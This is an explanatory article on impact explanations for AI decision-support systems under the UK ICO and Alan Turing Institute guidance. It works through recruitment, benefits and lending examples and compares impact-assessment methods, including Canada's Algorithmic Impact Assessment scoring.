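# Impact explanations for AI decision-support systems: telling affected people how a system's effects were considered and monitored

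## What is an impact explanation?

In an impact explanation, an organisation tells the people subject to an AI-assisted decision how that decision may affect them, what wider effects the system may have, how it assessed those effects, and how it will keep monitoring them. The idea comes from the UK, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, made it one of six types of explanation in their 2020 guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*.

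Suppose someone applies for a job with a large retailer. Software scores her CV against the advertised role and ranks it 212th, among four hundred others, and a recruiter works down the list from the top. An impact explanation would cover the effects of the ranking, including whether a low place means rejection or only a slower reading, and whether the score will be used for the retailer's other vacancies. It would also cover whether the retailer checked, before it started using the software, if it might push down older applicants or people with gaps in their work history, what the retailer did about anything it found, and who will notice if the ranking starts to shut out some group next year. She may well also want to know why she came 212th, but that calls for a different type of explanation.

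### Decision support and automated decisions

The retailer's software is an AI decision-support system: it produces a score, ranking, label or recommendation that informs a decision about a person, and a human makes or signs off that decision. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, whether it built the system or bought it. The applicant is the decision recipient. "Affected people" includes her and anyone else the decisions can affect, such as her family or a town where the retailer is the main employer. The duty to explain falls on the deployer because nobody can hold software to account. *Definitions*, a chapter of the ICO's 2020 guidance, sets out the principle that anyone who would expect an explanation from a human decision-maker should expect one from those accountable for the system.

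A solely automated decision is one with no meaningful human involvement. UK law has special rules for such decisions when they have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and the ICO uses the term automated decision-making (ADM) only for decisions that meet both conditions. The same software can be used for ADM or to support a human decision. *What is ADM?* (2026), part of a draft update to the ICO's guidance, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. This is ADM if the hospital triages patients on the system's prediction alone, but decision support if a nurse considers the prediction alongside what she sees and can overrule it.

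Much therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful". The law firm Browne Jacobson says in *Algorithms in the hiring room* that, in recruitment, a human must be able to genuinely influence the outcome before it takes effect, and must have the authority and competence to change it. A recruiter who merely validates the software's ranking does not meet this test.

Many employers seem to get this wrong. The ICO gathered evidence from about 30 employers for its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*. The tools it looked at included CV sifting and ranking, candidate scoring, behavioural analysis and shortlisting, according to Carter (2026), writing for the law firm Kingsley Napley. Most of the employers believed they were using decision support, according to Browne Jacobson, but the ICO's key finding was that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions (quoted in Chambers and Partners'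 *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*).

The 2020 guidance covers both kinds of decision, so a deployer can explain a decision without first settling its legal category. But it must describe the human's role truthfully. If the retailer tells the applicant that a recruiter decides, but in practice the recruiter never reads below the fortieth name, the retailer has misinformed her about the most important consequence of her rank.

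### How common such decisions are

Nobody has a good count of how many organisations use AI decision-support systems. The most recent UK figures are in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a cost-benefit study of the regulator's draft guidance, and most of them concern automated decision-making (ADM) rather than decision support. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using ADM, and the share among large businesses was 10%.

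Finance is much further along in using AI. In 2024, 75% of UK financial firms reported using it, and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making (ADM), though only 2% of the automated uses were fully autonomous. The last two figures are hard to reconcile with the ICO's strict definition of ADM. The Bank of England, which ran the survey, was presumably also counting partly automated decisions, many of which would be decision support in the sense used here. In the survey, 62% of the automated uses were rated low in importance, but the rest include credit scoring, which can determine whether a person gets a loan.

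The UK public sector has a register of algorithmic tools. Since 2024, central government departments have had to publish details of tools that significantly influence decisions with public effects, and by November 2025 the register held more than 100. Officials use them to score the risk of fraud in Universal Credit (the main UK working-age benefit), check compliance with child maintenance and choose which taxpayers to investigate. The count does not show how many people each tool affects.

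The 1% figure is best read as a minimum. The ICO points out that many organisations label their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" instead of ADM, and infers that true ADM is rare because humans remain involved in many of these systems. But in its recruitment report from the same month, the ICO found that the label was often wrong, which is a reason to doubt that inference. The ICO also cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they check automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures call for the same caution, because employers who misjudge their own role in a decision will also misreport it in a survey.

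### Where the guidance came from

In an independent review of the UK's AI industry in October 2017, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended that the ICO and the Turing develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. The government gave the two bodies this task in its AI Sector Deal of April 2018, according to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*. They called the work Project ExplAIn.

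The project published its interim report in June 2019, after engaging with industry and, partly through citizens' juries, with members of the public. Hubbard (2019), in the ICO blog post *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, introduced the report by asking whether people should get the same information about a criminal justice decision as about one in health care. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *ICO's Interim Report on Explaining AI* (2019), the report concluded that no single approach suits all AI decisions, and that company boards would have to back efforts to explain them. People from industry had worried that detailed explanations might confuse people, give away commercial secrets or help applicants game the system.

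The consultation draft of *Explaining decisions made with AI* (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2019) is dated 2 December. The ICO had hoped to publish a draft that summer and the final text in the autumn. It finalised the guidance on 20 May 2020 (LexBlog, 2020).

### Six types of explanation

The finding about context led the ICO and the Turing to describe six types of explanation instead of prescribing one standard explanation. A deployer can combine the types to suit the decision and the audience. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, the most relevant chapter here, divides each type into two parts. A process-based explanation shows how the deployer designed, governed and checked the system, and it can be much the same for everyone. An outcome-based explanation covers one decision and its consequences.

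| Type | What it tells people | Process-based part | Outcome-based part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons that led to a decision, in non-technical terms | How the deployer made sure that it could explain the model's results | Which factors drove this result, and how they apply to this person |
| Responsibility | Who develops, manages and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | Roles and accountability at each stage, including outside suppliers | How to request a review, how long it takes and what the reviewer will consider |
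| Data | What data went into a decision, and how | Sources and quality of the data for training and testing the model | The input data for this decision, and where it came from |
| Fairness | Steps to keep decisions unbiased, and whether this person had equitable treatment | Measures against bias, and the results of fairness tests | How similar people fared |
| Safety and performance | Steps to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | How the deployer measures and tests each of these | Assurance that the system ran properly for this decision, with its error rates and uncertainty |
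| Impact | Steps to consider and monitor effects on the individual and on wider society | How the deployer considered possible effects, what it did about them, and how it will monitor and reassess them | What the possible outcomes would mean for this person, and what might have led to a better one |

The two parts do not carry equal weight in every row. The ICO concedes that a responsibility explanation is, strictly speaking, all process. The impact explanation also leans towards process, though the ICO's account of it is slightly inconsistent. The account begins with what the outcome of a decision means for the individual, but later describes the explanation as mainly a demonstration of forethought about "big picture" effects. It adds that the deployer should also consider the consequences for the individual, which the job applicant would probably put first.

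The types also overlap somewhat. In the ICO's scheme, telling the applicant what she could change to rank higher next time belongs to the impact explanation, but helping people change their behaviour is also a stated purpose of the rationale explanation. Only the impact explanation covers the system's effects on society at large and a plan for reviewing those effects later. Much of this can be explained in advance, which is why the ICO considers the impact explanation well suited to delivery before a decision.

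The ICO intends an impact explanation to help people understand the possible consequences, good and bad, so that they have some control over whether and how they take part, and also to reassure them. These two purposes can conflict. Suppose the retailer's tests show that the software marks down people who return to work after caring for a relative, and that its fix has only partly worked. Telling applicants this would help them decide what to do, but it would not reassure them. When the ICO writes that an impact explanation "may help reassure people that the use of AI will be of benefit", it assumes that the deployer has checked and found a benefit.

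### Two neighbouring ideas

An impact explanation is written for the people a system affects, and it draws on the organisation's impact assessment, a structured study of the system's likely effects. The best-known kind of assessment is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which UK and European law requires before uses of personal data that are likely to put people at high risk. A DPIA helps those responsible for a system decide whether and how to go ahead. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a Turing workbook that shares its name with the guidance and is built around an AI recruitment tool, advises organisations to document their impact and risk assessment and how they acted on it, because they will need those records for the explanation. An organisation can produce either the assessment or the explanation without the other. For example, a retailer may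 carry out a careful DPIA and tell applicants nothing about it, or publish a reassuring web page with no study behind it.

A second confusion comes from the guidance itself, which also uses "impact" to mean a factor in choosing between explanations. The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists five factors that a deployer should weigh when deciding which of the six explanation types to put first: the domain, the data, the urgency of the decision, the audience and the "impact on the individual". Impact here means how much is at stake. The ICO's examples range from life-and-death decisions in health care to an airport system that directs people to a ticket counter.

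High stakes are a reason to give an impact explanation, but they are equally a reason to give fairness and safety explanations. Urgency and the use of biological or medical data are reasons to put the impact explanation first. People with little time mostly want to know what happens next, and patients cannot change their biological or medical data and may have little wish to dispute it. An impact explanation can also be appropriate when the stakes are low for each person. The ICO gives the example of advertising that shows leadership roles mainly to men. Missing one advertisement does a woman very little harm, but the effect on society may be considerable, and the ICO says that this makes explanations of fairness and social impact more important.

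### The standing of the guidance

The 2020 guidance sets out good practice but is not a statutory code. The ICO takes statutory codes into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). A deployer does not break the law merely by giving no impact explanation, but data protection law separately requires it to tell people about the consequences of some solely automated decisions.

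After the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025 and loosened the rules on ADM, the ICO marked the guidance as under review and liable to change. In July 2026 that notice was still on the chapter of definitions, though no longer on the introduction to Part 1. No new text has followed. Rijo reports that in October 2026 the ICO still listed *Explaining decisions made with AI* among the existing guidance it was building on. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a 13 November report on online advertising, described the regulator's code of practice on AI and ADM as forthcoming. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses that code. The 2020 guidance is therefore still current in December 2026, and its one-sentence definition of an impact explanation matches word for word the one Leslie and Briggs printed in 2021.

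The guidance from the ICO and the Turing is mainly about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The ICO covers generative AI and foundation models in separate guidance. This focus has dated the advice on rationale explanations more than the advice on impact, because a deployer can study how a ranking affects applicants without knowing how the model produced it.

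## What must an impact explanation show?

The ICO's account of an impact explanation has five items: the effects considered, how the deployer considered them, the steps taken to reduce harm and increase benefit, the monitoring plan, and what each possible outcome would mean for the person concerned. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, a set of teaching materials, repeats these items almost unchanged. A deployer could write a sentence for each item without giving any useful information. The guidance from the ICO and the Turing gives little help in avoiding this, and its worked example, on cancer diagnosis, has one line for each half of the impact explanation.

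### The effects, and how the deployer considered them

An adequate impact explanation names specific effects, including harmful ones, and says who they may affect. The ICO and the Turing want recipients to know the possible positive and negative effects on individuals and on society. For example, a hospital that uses software to sort patients by urgency could write that patients whose urgency the software underestimates may wait several hours longer, and that this is more likely to happen to people who struggle to describe their symptoms in English. "We have considered the impact of our system on patients and the wider community" doesn't tell patients how the system might affect them. A sentence is probably too general if another organisation could paste it into its own notice unchanged.

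A list of effects can also be specific and true but contain only benefits. This omission is harder to spot, because each item looks like an answer. A patient may read that the software shortens the average wait without learning that her own might get longer.

The ICO says that a deployer should "clearly show" affected people the process it went through to consider the system's effects. At a minimum, people need to know who did the work, whether they did it before the system went into use, what evidence they had, and whether they asked anyone in the recipient's position. People would learn more from a single finding of a data protection impact assessment than from a statement that the deployer completed one.

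### Steps taken, and the plan to monitor

The ICO asks for the steps taken to mitigate negative impacts "on society", which, read literally, would leave out impacts on individuals. But in *The principles to follow*, it also wants deployers to tell decision recipients how they have reduced harmful effects as far as possible, so the sensible reading covers both.

The deployer should tie each step to the effect it is meant to reduce and say how much of the harm remains. "We have trained our staff and encrypted your data" may be true, but it is irrelevant to someone who was rejected for a job because of a low score. The remaining harm matters most to recipients because they may still suffer it. Few deployers could honestly promise that their use of AI "will not harm or impair" people's wellbeing, though the ICO says that reflecting on impacts helps them explain this. Most applicants for a job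 are unsuccessful, some of them by mistake, and a system that helps to choose between them will harm somebody. Deployers can keep a promise to reduce harm as far as possible, which the ICO asks for a few lines later.

Benefits need similar care, because the deployer often receives most of them. Software that halves a recruiter's reading time benefits applicants only if the employer passes some of the gain on to them, for instance by replying to everyone within a week.

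A monitoring plan states what the deployer will measure, how often, who will do it, and which results will require it to act. "We monitor our systems regularly" gives none of these details. A true statement about monitoring something else, usually the model's accuracy, is more misleading, because effects can get worse while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a lender starts using its credit score to set customers' overdraft limits as well. The score predicts default as well as before, but a low score now does customers more harm because it also reduces their overdraft limit.

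The guidance makes it easy to monitor a model without monitoring its effects on people. The ICO and the Turing list the records that a deployer should keep at each stage and the types of explanation that those records support. They group monitoring after deployment with model building and testing, and link these records to the rationale, data, fairness, and safety and performance explanations, but not to the impact explanation. A deployer that followed this part of the list exactly would know how often it had re-examined the model, but it might know nothing about what had happened to the people affected.

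### What each outcome would mean for this person

For each possible outcome, the recipient needs to know what happens next, how long the effect lasts, whether anyone will use the result for another purpose, and whether they can reverse it. A lender that writes "your application may be approved or declined" lists the outcomes but not their consequences. An applicant would want to know whether applying will leave a record on their credit file that other lenders can see, and how soon they can reapply.

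An impact explanation should also cover the effects of mistaken results. In the cancer example, the ICO and the Turing point out that a false positive (the system detects a cancer that is not there) could seriously affect the patient's mental health. A hospital that described only the effects of correct results would leave out an outcome that some patients will experience.

The guidance is inconsistent about what this part should contain. The chapter on explanation types covers the consequences of the different possible outcomes, while the annexe on cancer diagnosis calls for "the actual impacts of the AI system on the patient". A hospital can describe possible consequences before the scan, but it can learn the actual effects only afterwards, when the patient can no longer decide whether to take part. Since the ICO's main purpose is to give people some control over their involvement, the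 possible consequences should come first.

### From wellbeing to a usable statement

A deployer that does not know which effects to look for can start with "reflect on impacts", one of the four principles in the guidance. Under this principle, the ICO lists six aspects of individual wellbeing and seven of the wellbeing of wider society, all very general. The table shortens all thirteen and pairs each with an illustrative question that an employer might ask about hiring software.

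| Aspect of wellbeing | A question it raises in hiring |
|---|---|
| *Individual* | |
| Physical, emotional and mental integrity | How will people take a rejection that arrives within minutes? |
| Free and informed decisions about one's own life | Do applicants know about the software before they apply? |
| Autonomy and the power to express oneself | Can people describe their experience in their own words without losing out? |
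| Flourishing, and pursuing one's own life plans | Does the software count a change of career against people? |
| A private life independent of the technology's transformative effects | Does the employer look at anything outside the application, such as social media? |
| The capacity to contribute to social groups and the community | Does voluntary work count as experience? |
| *Wider society* | |
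| Human connection and social cohesion | Does an applicant ever deal with a person? |
| Diversity, participation and inclusion | Who stops applying once the software is in use? |
| Hearing all voices and weighing all opinions seriously | Has anyone asked past applicants what they think? |
| Equal treatment and social equity | Do staff referrals keep the jobs within the same circles? |
| AI as a support for fair and equal treatment under the law | Can a rejected applicant get the evidence to bring a discrimination claim? |
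| Innovation that serves as many people as possible | Who benefits from the time saved? |
| Effects on people elsewhere, the biosphere and future generations | What happens if most employers buy the same software? |

Not every aspect will matter for every system, and recipients do not need to see the whole list. They do not need the ICO's wording either, because nobody can use or dispute a claim such as "We safeguard your autonomy".

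To make an impact explanation usable, an employer has to identify which of the applicant's choices the system affects, work out how, and give her something she can do about it. Suppose the software searches applicants' written answers for particular terms. This affects the applicant's choice of how to describe herself, and someone who learned the trade abroad or in another industry may use different words for the same skills. The employer can then write: "Our software looks for particular terms in your answers, so it may undervalue experience that you describe in other words. If you think this applies to you, tick the box on the last page and a recruiter will read your answers." An employer that has no such box cannot finish the statement, and ideally it will discover this before it starts using the software.

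The ICO does not say how much of this work is enough. It gives deployers one question to ask themselves about impact, which is whether they have "sufficiently considered" the wellbeing of affected individuals and communities from start to finish, but it does not define "sufficiently". By comparison, it gives them four questions about fairness and four about safety and performance.

### Borders with the other types

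The safety and performance explanation covers error rates, and the fairness explanation covers gaps between groups. The impact explanation covers how either one affects people's lives. All the facts and figures in these examples are invented.

| Fact | Where it belongs | What the impact explanation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-detection software wrongly flags 5 in every 100 healthy patients | Safety and performance | A flagged patient has a second scan and waits about two weeks for the result, which many people find very distressing |
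| A fraud score flags lone parents' benefit claims twice as often as other claims | Fairness | Officials suspend payment on a flagged claim for up to five weeks, so more lone parents fall behind with the rent |
| A lender trained its model on customers from before a rise in interest rates | Data | Some people will get loans that they can no longer afford to repay |

The ICO and the Turing accept that the same step, such as collecting representative data, may appear in several types of explanation. They see the impact explanation as the place to say in simple terms what the step does for society, for instance by making it less likely that minority groups systematically lose out. The ICO also describes one part of fairness as the absence of discriminatory or inequitable "impacts on the lives" of people, which seems to overlap with the impact explanation. The choice of heading matters little,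 but replacing the consequence with an error rate matters a great deal, because most people cannot work out the consequence from the rate.

Some effects would not appear under any of the other headings. A second Turing Institute workbook describes a fictional model that estimates whether a child referred to social services will go into care within six months. The workbook also reports real concerns, including that automation is harming the relationship between social workers and families. A model could cause this harm even if it were accurate, and equally accurate for every group. Parents who know that a past referral or drug treatment counts towards a risk score may stop confiding in their social worker.

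### Advice on getting a different outcome

An explanation that tells a recipient what she could have done differently must include a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. The ICO says this can help her do better next time or give her grounds to challenge the decision.

The ICO's account of fairness also uses counterfactuals. The deployer changes something that should make no difference, such as the applicant's ethnicity, and checks whether the result stays the same. For the impact explanation, the deployer instead varies what the applicant could have done differently and reports which changes would have altered the result.

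The advice works best when the factor is within the person's control and clearly connected to the decision. The ICO and the Turing give the example of a bank that bases a loan decision on a customer's financial activity. The customer may be able to change her spending and apply again, whereas a patient cannot change the genetic data behind a diagnosis. The ICO and the Turing therefore tell developers to ask whether the model's inputs include features that people can change, and whether these give them reasonable options. If not, the deployer should leave the advice out, because it doesn't help someone to hear, for example, that she would have got the job with a different degree.

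A harder problem is that most of these models find correlations rather than causes. Developers build them to minimise errors, and a factor can help predict an outcome without influencing it. Suppose past employees who held a certain certificate did well because keen people tended to take the course. "With this certificate, you would have been invited to interview" is then true of the software, but an applicant who spends £600 on the course will be no better at the job. If enough people take the course for this reason, the certificate will also stop identifying the keen ones, and the next version of the model may give it less weight.

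Factors also tend to change together. An applicant who gains years of experience has often held more jobs too, and if the model raises her score for the first and lowers it for the second, her score may not change. The ICO and the Turing ask developers to understand such interactions before they offer people alternatives. Even then, the alternatives cover only the software's output, and where a human makes the final decision, a better score might not have changed it.

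An explanation may help someone challenge a decision even if it gives them no advice they can follow. The ICO and the Turing describe a job candidate who spent several years caring full-time for her family. A model rejects her because, in its data, long periods of unemployment are correlated with poor performance at work. "You would have been invited if you had been in work for the past four years" is no use as advice because she cannot change the past. But she can learn from it that the model treated caring as unemployment, and she can ask a person to review that. The ICO and the Turing say that the reviewer would then have to consider whether the correlation should count for much in her case. A deployer should therefore recommend only changes that people can make and that are worth making, but it may still need to disclose factors that fail this test.

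### The Turing's hiring tool

The workbook by Leslie and Briggs includes a case to which these requirements can be applied. A fictional company receives hundreds of applications for each vacancy and is considering software that would predict which candidates are a good fit and determine whom to interview. The company plans to train the model on more than 6,000 applications from the past five years. A colleague warns that the application process has changed over that time, so the records may not be comparable.

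Leslie and Briggs call the tool "AI-assisted", but they also write that the AI system will make the decision and feed it into an automated email. A hiring manager can personalise the email. Unless someone can also change the decision, it is solely automated, and the explanation has to include that fact.

The workbook has checklists for the responsibility, data and fairness explanations but none for impact. The workshop groups in the Turing Institute's social care workbook cover the same three types. In the full guidance, the ICO and the Turing make the product manager responsible for defining a system's potential impacts on affected people. Leslie and Briggs describe eight roles for the team in the hiring case, including a product manager, but none of the roles includes this duty.

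A checklist for impact might look like this, with the team members best placed to answer in brackets:

- What does "good fit" mean? Did the model learn to predict whom recruiters invited, whom they hired, or who did well in the job? Whom does that favour? (HR expert, data scientist)
- What happens to someone after an invitation or a rejection, including a mistaken one? Does the score affect later applications? (hiring manager)
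- Which applicants would a mistaken rejection hurt most, and how did the team find out? (HR expert)
- What could the tool do beyond the applicants themselves, for instance to the make-up of the workforce, to pay, or to who bothers to apply? (senior management)
- Who considered these effects, when, and did they ask any past applicants? (product manager)
- What did the company change as a result, and what harm remains? (product manager, data scientist)
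- Which benefits reach applicants? (senior management)
- What will the company measure once the tool is in use, how often, and which result will oblige it to redo the assessment? (product manager, compliance officer)
- Which inputs can an applicant change, and which changes is the company willing to recommend? (data scientist, HR expert)

The opening question matters because the system's effects depend on what "good fit" means, which Leslie and Briggs do not define. A model trained on whom recruiters invited will reproduce the recruiters' habits, including the bad ones. If it is trained instead on who did well in the job, it can learn only from people the company hired, so it has little evidence about anyone unlike them.

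Leslie and Briggs list fifteen possible inputs. A job applicant can easily change four of them before she next applies: the salary she asks for, her list of up to five skills, and the wording of her expression of interest and of her answers to set questions. Six are effectively fixed: her gender, race, ethnicity, and the institution, subject and result of a degree she already has. The other five are her qualifications, years of experience, number of past roles, previous job titles, and whether someone at the company referred her. These change slowly, in only one direction, or with the help of people she may not know.

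An input can be easy to change and still be a poor subject for advice. The form requires applicants to enter a salary figure. If asking for less improves the chance of an interview, the company could truthfully tell applicants so, and many would then ask for less. Successful applicants would earn less as a result, and pay across the company might fall. Advice about wording is less harmful, but it helps people match the search terms without making them better at the job.

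### A weak explanation and an adequate one

The company might publish this on its careers page:

> We use AI to help us find the right people quickly and fairly. We have carefully considered its impact on applicants and society, and have taken steps to minimise any risks. We monitor the system regularly. If your application is successful, we will invite you to an interview.

This mentions all five requirements but satisfies none of them. It also hides that software makes the decision, and reading it does not enable an applicant to do anything new.

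An adequate version is below, one statement at a time. Every figure and commitment in it is invented.

| What the company tells applicants | What this lets an applicant do |
|---|---|
| Software decides who gets an interview. Unless we say otherwise below, nobody reads the applications that it turns down. | Decide whether to take part on these terms |
| About 400 people apply for each job, and we interview 40. | Judge her chances, and keep applying elsewhere |
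| A rejection applies to this job only. We do not reuse the score, and you can apply for another job with us at once. | Apply again without fearing that the first result will follow her |
| Before we started, our HR and data teams tried the software on 1,000 past applications. Our recruiters had invited 100 of these people to interview, and the software would have turned down 15 of them. | Take a rejection less personally, and see that it may be worth disputing |
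| Nine of those 15 had taken a career break of a year or more, although only 20 of the 100 had done so. They would have lost an interview that a recruiter thought they deserved. | Recognise that she is at particular risk, if she has had a break |
| A recruiter now reads every application that shows such a break, so please give the dates. | Put the break on her CV instead of hiding it |
| The software can still miss people who describe their experience in unusual terms. We have not found a way to correct this. | Use the wording of the advertisement, or ask for a recruiter |
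| The salary you ask for does not affect the decision. | Ask for what she wants |
| The software learned from people who applied here in the past five years, so it may favour people like our present staff. | Weigh the wider effect, and raise it with the company, a union or the press |
| Every six months, our HR director compares the people who apply with the people we interview, and publishes the results here. If applicants with career breaks are less than 80% as likely as others to get an interview, we will stop using the software and reassess it. | Look up the latest results before she applies, and hold the company to its promise |
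| If we turn you down, you have seven days to ask a recruiter to read your application. We do not start interviews until those requests have been dealt with. | Get a second decision while there are still interviews to be had |

Some of these statements draw on other types of explanation. The nine out of 15 figure is a fairness result, and the right to have a recruiter read the application would normally appear under responsibility. The table includes them because the consequences make little sense without them. The statement about how the software learned is the least useful to an individual applicant, who can do little about the make-up of a company's workforce. Most statements about society probably have the same limitation, and may be more useful to unions, campaigners and journalists than to applicants.

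The adequate version is several times as long as the weak one, but the extra writing is a small part of the work. Before the company could write most of it, it had to run the test, pay recruiters to read more applications, and take salary out of the model.

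## How are a system's effects worked out before it is used?

An organisation can explain how it considered a system's effects only if it did consider them. It does most of this work in its impact assessment, before the system goes into use, and the steps are similar whichever method it follows. Staff describe the decision and what would happen without the system, identify the people affected, list and rate the possible effects, choose ways to reduce the harm, decide whether to go ahead, and record their reasons. The results also help determine how full the explanation needs to be, according to the ICO's *Task 1*, another chapter of the 2020 guidance.

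### The steps, worked through on one system

Suppose a benefits agency pays housing support to 200,000 households. Each year its officials pick 10,000 claims at random, check them, and suspend payment for three weeks while they do so. They find errors in 800. The agency is considering software that would score every claim for the risk of error, so that officials could check the 10,000 highest-scoring claims instead. (These figures, and all the others in this example, are invented.)

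The team has to start by describing the decision correctly. The software produces a risk score, but the decision that matters to a household is whether the agency stops its money. A team that wrote "the system identifies claims for review" would probably assess the accuracy of the score but not whether the household could still pay its rent if the money stopped.

To judge whether the software would be an improvement, the team then needs to know what happens without it. At present, 9,200 households a year lose three weeks' payment although nothing is wrong with their claims. The team tries the software on past claims and expects it to find errors in 2,000 of the 10,000, so 8,000 households would lose payment needlessly. That is 1,200 fewer than now. Other options to compare include a clearer application form, which might prevent many of the errors, and checking claims without suspending payment.

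The next step is to identify the people affected. Besides the claimants, they include claimants' children, landlords waiting for rent, the officials who do the checks, and people who are entitled to support but have not applied. Claimants also need to be divided into groups, because the system affects them differently. Households with irregular earnings, such as those of people on zero-hours contracts, make up 15% of claimants but receive 45% of the mistaken flags in the trial. Their needless suspensions would rise from about 1,380 a year to 3,600, while other claimants' would fall from 7,820 to 4,400.

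To list the effects, the team can take each possible result in turn, including the wrong ones, and ask what happens next to each group. It should also ask how people will change their behaviour once they know about the software. Four of the effects might look like this:

| Possible effect | Severity | Number each year | Likelihood | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A household needlessly loses three weeks' payment | Serious | 8,000 (now 9,200) | Almost certain | Mostly, though the agency doesn't refund late fees |
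| A household loses its home after a needless suspension | Very severe | 58 (now 53) | 1% of suspended households with irregular earnings, 0.5% of others | Rarely |
| Officials find an error sooner, so the household has less to repay | Moderate benefit | 1,200 more households | Likely | Not applicable |
| People who are entitled to support stop claiming it | Serious | Unknown | Possible | Slowly |

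The row on lost homes is the most worrying. The software makes fewer mistakes than random selection, but more of them fall on people with little money saved, so more people lose their homes. A rating of "unlikely" can mislead on its own, because even though any one household is unlikely to lose its home, the agency should expect it to happen about once a week.

When choosing mitigations, the team should first look for one that removes the harm at its source. For example, the agency could keep paying people while it checks their claims. It might not recover all of the money, but no household would miss a rent payment because its claim was being checked. A hardship fund would be cheaper, but it would help only people who hear of it and manage to apply. Mitigations can cause harm too, so the team has to rate the effects again after choosing them. For instance, if the agency keeps paying and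 then reclaims overpayments all at once, the households that were overpaid would suddenly lose money later.

Someone with the authority to stop the project then decides whether to go ahead, preferably before the agency signs a contract. The record should include the options the team rejected and any disagreement among its members. *Explaining decisions made with AI* asks organisations to start this reflection at the beginning of a project and return to it throughout, and practitioners seem to agree. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), participants expected to use such a template to guide a system's design, as well as to show compliance before launch.

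### Discussion, ratings and a risk index

The Alan Turing Institute's stakeholder impact assessment relies on discussion and produces a written record instead of a score. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for civil servants, has the project team begin with desk research on whom the system might affect and how. The team considers the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, such as age and disability, and anything else that could make people vulnerable. Its members also reflect on their own backgrounds. If none of them has lived on benefits, they may underestimate how three weeks without payment would affect a family. They then decide how closely to involve affected people, in proportion to the risks they have identified.

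The team first estimates the risk without any outsiders, then uses that estimate to decide whether to involve them. This is somewhat circular, because a danger that only outsiders can see will not prompt the team to invite them. Leslie and colleagues reduce the problem by having the team reconsider its choice at each later assessment, and by urging it to consider involving people even when the risk looks small.

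In the companion volume *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two*, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) ask teams to assess a system's effects at the design stage, again once they have trained and tested the model, and more times after launch. At the design stage, the team first considers whether AI is the right solution, given the processes, data and staff it already has. It then examines the target variable, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. For example, the benefits agency might want to catch fraud but have a model that predicts errors of every kind, which people with complicated lives make more often.

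After that, the template has five questions about effects on individuals and twelve about relationships, society and the biosphere (one of the twelve appears twice). The team adds its own questions about its sector. All this covers more than a data protection impact assessment, which the organisation may still have to complete.

Open questions are good at bringing out effects that fixed categories would miss, but the answers are hard to compare. The template has no separate rating for likelihood or reversibility, and no rule for resolving conflicts between values. Leslie and colleagues suggest considering a conflict in terms of consequences and then principles, and they accept that which should prevail may depend on the context. Two careful teams could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same system, and only their written reasons would show why.

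The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method (Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment) involves more rating. The Turing Institute drafted a version whose template is in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022). Assessors using it consider one right or freedom at a time. For human dignity, for instance, they consider whether people might be unsure if they are dealing with a machine. For each effect, they look up the gravity of the harm in a table, estimate how many people it reaches, note who is especially vulnerable to it, and judge how irreversible it is. They also look for effects that build up over time, including effects on people's descendants. The Council adopted a revised method in November 2024, in which assessors rate the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each harm.

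The 2022 draft combined severity and likelihood into one index by adding them. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) identifies this as the draft's most serious flaw. For example, assessors rating both from 1 to 4 might give the loss of a home 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood, and a delayed payment 2 and 3. Adding the ratings gives both harms a score of 5, while multiplying them gives the loss of the home 4 and the delayed payment 6. If the assessors rank by severity first and use likelihood only to break ties, the loss of the home comes first. The choice of rule therefore determines which harm the organisation deals with first. None of the three rules is neutral, because a severity rating of 4 does not mean that a harm is twice as bad as one rated 2.

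### Canada's score

Canada's federal government has gone furthest in giving assessments a numerical score. Under a federal directive, departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients (Government of Canada, 2025). They complete it at the start of design and again before the system goes into production.

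The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of up to 169, and the mitigation answers add up to a separate score of up to 77. A department that gets at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, puts the system in one of four levels: Level I (up to 25%, little to no impact), Level II (26% to 50%, moderate), Level III (51% to 75%, high) or Level IV (76% and over, very high).

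Suppose the benefits agency were a Canadian department. The last column gives invented scores for its software.

| Area | Questions | Maximum | Benefits software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **96** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 3 |
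| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 59 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The mitigation score is 62 out of 77, or 80.5%, so the department can make the deduction.
2. The current score is 96 less 15%, which is 81.6.
3. As a share of the maximum, that is 81.6 ÷ 169, or 48.3%, which is Level II.

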